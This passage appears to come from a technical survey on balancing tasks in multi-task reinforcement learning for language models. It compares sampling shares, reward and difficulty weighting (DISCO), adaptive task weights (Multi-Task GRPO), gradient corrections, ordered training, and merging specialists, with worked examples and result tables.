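- **Rewards.** Within a task, gradients shrank as the average reward rose. There was no consistent pattern across tasks.
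- **Length.** FinQA has long prompts, averaging 1,162 tokens, and large gradients. But arithmetic has the shortest prompts, at 105 tokens, and the largest gradients in its mixture. Response length explained the differences no better.

They attribute the imbalance to inherent differences between tasks and acknowledge that they cannot say what those differences are.

### Fixed sampling shares

The simplest way to control a task's influence is to choose its share of the prompts. *Apriel-Reasoner* compared several training mixtures and kept the one that did best on held-out validation problems: 40% mathematics, 25% code, 15% logic puzzles, 10% instruction following and 10% function calling. This trial and error accounts for gradient size, data quality and transfer between domains without having to separate them, but it requires one training run per mixture, and the best shares may change during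 training.

Even fixed shares need active control if the trainer uses responses as they finish, because short and easily checked ones arrive first. In the first recorded stretch of the Apriel run, function calling made up 20.5% of completed responses instead of 10%, and logic puzzles 5.7% instead of 15%. The sampler corrects this by comparing each domain's target share w with its share c of the responses completed so far:

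α = w / c, limited to between 0.1 and 10

It then draws domains with probabilities proportional to w · α. For logic puzzles, α is 15 / 5.7 ≈ 2.6, which raises their weight from 15 to 39. For function calling, α is about 0.49, which lowers the weight from 10 to 5. By step 250, the completed shares were on average within 0.03 percentage points of their targets. The developers did not train a matching model without the correction, so its effect on accuracy is unknown.

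### Weights for rare domains and hard prompts

Sometimes a domain is rare because few prompts exist for it. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO Balances the Scales*, keep the lopsided mixture and multiply the rewards instead. Their advantage is

A = w_dom · w_diff · (r − group mean)

They leave out the division by the group spread, which would cancel both weights. If a domain supplies a share q of the prompts, its weight is

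w_dom = log(1 + 1/q)

They also tried the square of this weight, and 1/q. In their training sets, one of four domains supplied 75% of the prompts and the others about 8.3% each. The logarithm gives the large domain a weight of 0.85 and the others 2.6, which reduces the large domain's share of the total weight from 75% to about 50%. With 1/q, every domain has a share of 25%. The squared logarithm gives almost the same shares with these training sets, so the experiments hardly distinguish it from 1/q. The plain logarithm had the highest average accuracy on all three models tested.

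The second weight depends on the share p of correct responses in the group:

w_diff = 1 / (p + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With this weight alone, a wrong response gets an advantage of about −1 and a correct one gets (1 − p) / p. One correct response in eight therefore gets +7, compared with +2.65 under GRPO. If the verifier accepted that response by mistake, the mistake gets +7 too.

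For large groups the expected gradient is ∇p / p, the gradient of log p. Raising a prompt's pass rate from 10% to 20% then counts 3.8 times as much as raising it from 50% to 60%, compared with 1.4 times as much under GRPO. The weight favours difficult prompts, although Zhou and colleagues describe it as favouring prompts on which the model is uncertain. A group with one correct response out of eight gets seven times the weight of a group with seven correct, even though the two groups are equally mixed.

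They trained six small models on 4,000 prompts each, with exact matching as the only grader. DISCO had the highest average accuracy on five of the six. The gain over GRPO was 4.4 points for Qwen3-0.6B, from 36.5% to 40.9%, and at most 1.7 points for the others. For three models they also tested the weights separately:

| Model | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | Domain weight only | Difficulty weight only | Both |
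|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 46.17% | 47.14% | 45.91% | 46.05% | 47.80% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64.97% | 64.85% | 64.99% | 64.73% | 64.91% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.29% | 25.97% | 26.98% | 27.88% | 27.94% |

Dr. GRPO is the right comparison for the domain weight, since neither divides by the spread. With the domain weight, scores were 1.2 points lower than with Dr. GRPO on the first model, almost the same on the second and 1.0 point higher on the third. On the Llama model, nearly all of DISCO's gain came from the difficulty weight. The results therefore give little support to weighting by frequency alone.

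Unbalanced training data also did little damage in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the model tested for this effect. It averaged 46.7% after GRPO on a balanced mixture and between 45.8% and 46.4% on the four unbalanced ones. Favouring rare domains can lower accuracy on the common one. When mathematics dominated the training set, DISCO lowered Qwen3-0.6B's score on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K from 58.9% to 55.2%.

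### How zero-variance groups change the mixture

A task's share of the prompts can differ from its share of the groups that produce a gradient. Suppose a batch has 100 prompts from each of three tasks, with eight responses per prompt, and every response within a task has the same chance of being correct.

| Task | Pass rate | Zero-variance groups | Useful groups | Share of useful groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
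| Mathematics | 0.5 | 1 | 99 | 52% |
| Instruction following | 0.9 | 43 | 57 | 30% |
| Logic puzzles | 0.05 | 66 | 34 | 18% |

Equal sampling gives mathematics almost three times as many useful groups as logic puzzles. To get 100 useful groups from each task, the trainer would have to sample about 101 prompts from mathematics, 297 from logic puzzles and 176 from the other task. These numbers change as the policy learns. Once the pass rate in mathematics reaches 0.99, eight of its 100 groups are useful, and its share of all useful groups falls to 8%.

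Prompts in real tasks vary in difficulty, which makes zero-variance groups more common. If the policy always solves half of the mathematics prompts and never solves the other half, the average pass rate is still 0.5, but no group is useful because they all have zero variance.

DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, discards zero-variance groups and samples more prompts until the batch is full. The new prompts come from the same mixture, so the batch still ends up about 52% mathematics and 18% logic puzzles. The sampler in *Apriel-Reasoner* has the same limitation, because it counts responses before the trainer discards any.

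A developer could instead leave the sampling unchanged and triple the weight of each logic group. Logic's expected contribution would then match that of mathematics, but it would be noisier because it would come from only 34 groups.

### Shifting weight towards the weakest task

Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, adjust the task weights during training and make the sampler deliver them. They start from the goal of maximising the average reward while keeping the gap between any two tasks below a limit ε. They turn this into a problem in which the policy maximises, and the task weights z minimise,

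z₁J₁ + … + z_KJ_K + (ε/2) · (|z₁ − 1/K| + … + |z_K − 1/K|)

where K is the number of tasks, J_k is the average reward on task k, and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The last term penalises weights that are far from equal.

If ε is zero, the minimum puts all the weight on the task with the lowest reward. When Ramesh and colleagues trained a model this way, one task got nearly all the weight until another became the worst. Countdown, the easiest task, got almost none after the early steps.

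Methods of this kind usually raise the weight of tasks with a high loss. The GRPO loss cannot play that role. Apart from the limits on the size of updates, the GRPO objective for a task is the average of

(π_new / π_old) · A

A zero-variance group adds nothing to this average, whether its responses are all correct or all wrong, so the average is the same for a task the model has mastered and one it cannot do at all. Groups with mixed results also add nothing, because before the update every ratio is 1 and the advantages in a group sum to zero. Ramesh and colleagues therefore use the average reward J_k itself.

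To prevent the collapse, they add a measure of progress. I_k is the change that the latest update made to task k's GRPO objective, and the two signals combine into

s_k = I_k + λJ_k

The weights come from a set of scores ξ, which the method updates with a step size β:

ξ_k ← ξ_k − β · z_k · (s_k − weighted mean of s)

z_k = e^(ξ_k) / (e^(ξ₁) + … + e^(ξ_K))

A task gains weight if its s is below the weighted mean. Suppose three tasks have equal weights and average rewards of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, with λ = β = 1 and no recent progress. The mean of s is 0.5, so the scores change by −0.1, 0 and +0.1, and the new weights are 30%, 33% and 37%. Repeating the step keeps moving weight to the third task. But if the third task has just improved by 0.3, its s rises to 0.5, the same as the second task's, and the weights become 31%, 34% and 34%. A large λ gives more weight to the worst task, and a small λ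 favours tasks that have stopped improving.

The sampler then converts the weights into target numbers of useful groups. It keeps a running estimate ρ_k of the share of zero-variance groups in each task and oversamples the task by a factor of

1 / (1 − ρ_k), up to a maximum of 5

For the logic puzzles above, the factor is about 3. The sampler discards the zero-variance groups, then runs a limited number of extra rounds to draw more prompts for any task that is still short. A task with 92% zero-variance groups would need a factor of 13, so it depends on these extra rounds.

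### What adaptive weights achieved

Ramesh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, on Zebra logic puzzles, and on ARC, where the model infers a rule from examples. Zero-variance groups were much more common in ARC than in Zebra.

| Method | Accuracy on the worst task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.3% | 52.0% |
| GRPO with adaptive weights only | 41.9% | 43.9% |
| DAPO | 52.6% | 65.2% |
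| New sampler with equal weights | 54.6% | 68.9% |
| Full method, λ = 0.25 | 58.8% | above DAPO |

On nine tasks (easy, medium and hard versions of the same three), the full method reached 46.3% on the worst task. It led GRPO by 16 to 28 points on the worst task, and DAPO by about 6.

In the three-task experiment, 22 of the 28 points gained over GRPO came from techniques already in DAPO. The new sampler added two points and the adaptive weights another four. Without the sampler, the weights raised the worst task's accuracy but cut the average by eight points. In that run, ARC had a weight of about 80% but supplied only about 45% of the useful groups.

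The extra sampling made each step about 10% slower than with DAPO, but with λ = 0.2 the full method reached 50% on the worst task in 38.6 hours, while DAPO took 98.0 hours. The method also did better with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, ARC and science questions, where the worst task reached 37.6%, compared with 25.0% with DAPO and 15.0% with GRPO.

It is less clear how much the measure of progress matters. A simpler version leaves it out and shrinks the scores ξ towards zero at each step, which keeps the weights closer to equal. With three tasks, the simpler version matched the full method on the worst task and had a higher average, but with nine tasks it did worse. In the nine-task setting, raising λ to favour the worst task also lowered average accuracy, so developers have to choose which to prioritise.

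Finding the worst task requires rewards that are comparable across tasks. All the tasks here had checkable answers, and the puzzles used the same reward rule, so the comparison was reasonable. In a mixture where checklist rewards average 0.8 and mathematics rewards 0.3, the method would shift weight to mathematics even if the checklist rewards were higher only because the checklist was lenient. Reward model scores are even harder to compare because their zero point is arbitrary. If a reward model scored writing, adding 10 to every score would make writing look like the best task and take away its weight. Ramesh and colleagues leave tasks without verifiable rewards as an open problem. One possible remedy is to measure each task's reward relative to its own starting value and a realistic target.

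Low reward and lack of progress both raise a task's weight, so the weight of a task that the policy cannot learn keeps rising. A maximum weight for each task would limit the training wasted on such tasks.

### Correcting the gradients themselves

Researchers who trained a single network on several tasks had met unequal gradients long before language models. GradNorm, from 2018, weights each task's loss so that the gradients in a shared layer have similar lengths, with longer ones for tasks whose loss has fallen less. PCGrad, from 2020, deals with conflict. If two gradients have a negative dot product, it removes from each the part that opposes the other:

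g₁ ← g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂

This example again uses two conflicting gradients, with lengths of 1 and 5 and a cosine of −0.5 between them. The table shows how far each combined update moves along each task's gradient.

| Update | Progress on task 1 | Progress on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | −1.5 | 4.5 |
| PCGrad | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| Both gradients rescaled to length 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

PCGrad stops the update from harming task 1, but task 2 still makes five times as much progress as task 1. In this example, giving the two tasks' gradients equal lengths leads to equal progress.

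Both methods need a separate gradient for every task, which takes a lot of compute for a model with billions of parameters. GradNorm also measures progress by the loss, and the GRPO loss is as misleading here as it is for setting task weights, so a version for reinforcement learning would have to use rewards instead.

*Multi-Task GRPO* contains an indirect, cheaper version of such a correction. Its derivation chooses the weights that minimise

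½ ‖z₁∇J₁ + … + z_K∇J_K‖² + λ(z₁J₁ + … + z_KJ_K)

where the gradients are those of the GRPO objectives. The effect of z_k on the first term is the dot product of task k's gradient with the combined update. For a small step, that product is proportional to I_k, the task's progress, so the trainer can measure the progress and skip the separate gradients. A task with a large gradient tends to have a large I_k and therefore loses weight, which works against the imbalance that Wu and colleagues found.

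Neither study tests the older methods on language models. Ramesh and colleagues compare their method with GRPO, DAPO and a curriculum that favours tasks with large advantages, while Wu and colleagues call for gradient-level corrections but don't try any. It is also unclear whether equal gradients are the right goal. By the inequality above, tasks with the same room for improvement can have very different gradients if their curvature differs, so making the gradients equal in length would not ensure equal learning.

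### Training the domains in order

A developer can avoid weighting tasks against each other by training on one domain at a time. The main danger is forgetting, since later training can undo earlier gains. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *OMNI-THINKER*, choose the order by measuring it. For each task they compute

performance after training on other tasks − performance of the original model

They then train on the tasks in order from least to most forgettable, so that little or no training comes after the most forgettable ones and could erase them. In their experiment, tasks with objective checks came first and open-ended tasks came last.

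They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four domains. A language model judged the creative writing by comparing pairs of responses, and the other three domains had rule-based rewards. They made the merged model by training a specialist in each domain and combining the specialists' parameters.

| Domain | Before training | Merged | Trained jointly | Trained in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 29.6 | 34.4 | 32.1 | 35.4 |
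| Mathematics | 55.9 | 57.1 | 58.2 | 59.6 |
| General questions | 41.5 | 49.8 | 48.8 | 52.2 |
| Creative writing | 74.2 | 67.5 | 83.0 | 84.2 |

Ordered training scored highest in all four domains. Li and colleagues report relative gains averaging 5.2% over joint training and 9.1% over merging. The differences in average score are 2.3 and 5.7 points. Merging did better than joint training on coding and general questions, but its average score was lower, mainly because it reduced the writing score below the original model's.

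Ramesh and colleagues found the opposite on their nine puzzle tasks. They trained on the three families in sequence, in two orders, and accuracy on each earlier family fell once training moved to the next. The best sequential run reached 41.1% on the worst task, compared with 46.3% for their joint method. Joint training under DAPO did about as well as that sequential run, so the result is clearer evidence for adaptive weights than for joint training. They also did not choose their orders by measuring forgetting, and the two orders gave noticeably different results. Ordered training may therefore work well only with a good order, and finding one takes a separate training run for each domain.

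### Training the domains apart

Specialists never share an update, so neither their reward scales nor their gradients can interfere during reinforcement learning, but the developer has to combine the specialists afterwards. *To Mix or To Merge*, the February 2026 comparison that found almost equal averages for mixed and merged models, also reports scores for each domain. The first column of scores is for the specialist in the benchmark's own domain, and the second is for a single student distilled from all five specialists.

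| Benchmark | Specialist | Distilled | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.7 | 80.6 | 81.2 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 70.4 | 74.5 | 73.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (code) | 65.0 | 63.3 | 63.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (code) | 58.9 | 58.9 | 56.6 |
| HLE (science) | 6.3 | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 53.8 | 55.2 | 53.6 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 90.9 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| IFBench (instructions) | 59.5 | 59.2 | 61.2 |
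| BFCL v3 (tool use) | 59.1 | 61.4 | 60.7 |

The mixed model beat the specialists on six of the nine benchmarks. A specialist kept a clear lead over it only in code. Adding data from other domains to the tool-use data improved tool use, but training on the other domains alone did not.

The mixed run achieved this without adaptive weights. It combined the five datasets, with shares ranging from 12% for tool use to 25% for mathematics. But Ramesh and colleagues saw plain GRPO neglect some tasks in their three-task experiment. The difference may be due to the starting point. Their experiment began from a base model, while the mixed run began after supervised fine-tuning on 14 million examples, which probably left fewer prompts that the model could never solve.

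Once the specialists are trained, merging them can take little extra compute. Training the five specialists took 15,779 GPU hours, and distillation added only 1,452. Combining the specialists' parameters directly needs no further training. Plain averaging gave a mean score of 53.7, but TIES-Merging, which drops small parameter changes and resolves conflicts in their signs, reached 61.0, close to the 61.6 for distillation. When each specialist was limited to 200 steps, so that specialist training and mixed training both used 1,000 steps in total, mixed training scored 4.2 points higher.

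The benchmark scores don't show a large difference in how well the models judge their own responses. The researchers asked each model whether its responses were correct, after it read either the final answer alone or the full reasoning. With the full reasoning, the average score was 83.3 before reinforcement learning, 82.3 for the model with merged parameters, 81.0 for the distilled model and 58.1 for the mixed model. On instruction following, the mixed model's score fell from 72.3 to 27.5. The researchers take this as a sign of interference between domains, although the mixed model also trained for 1,000 steps and each specialist for only 400. The loss would matter most to developers who want to use the trained policy as a grader, for example to mark checklists.
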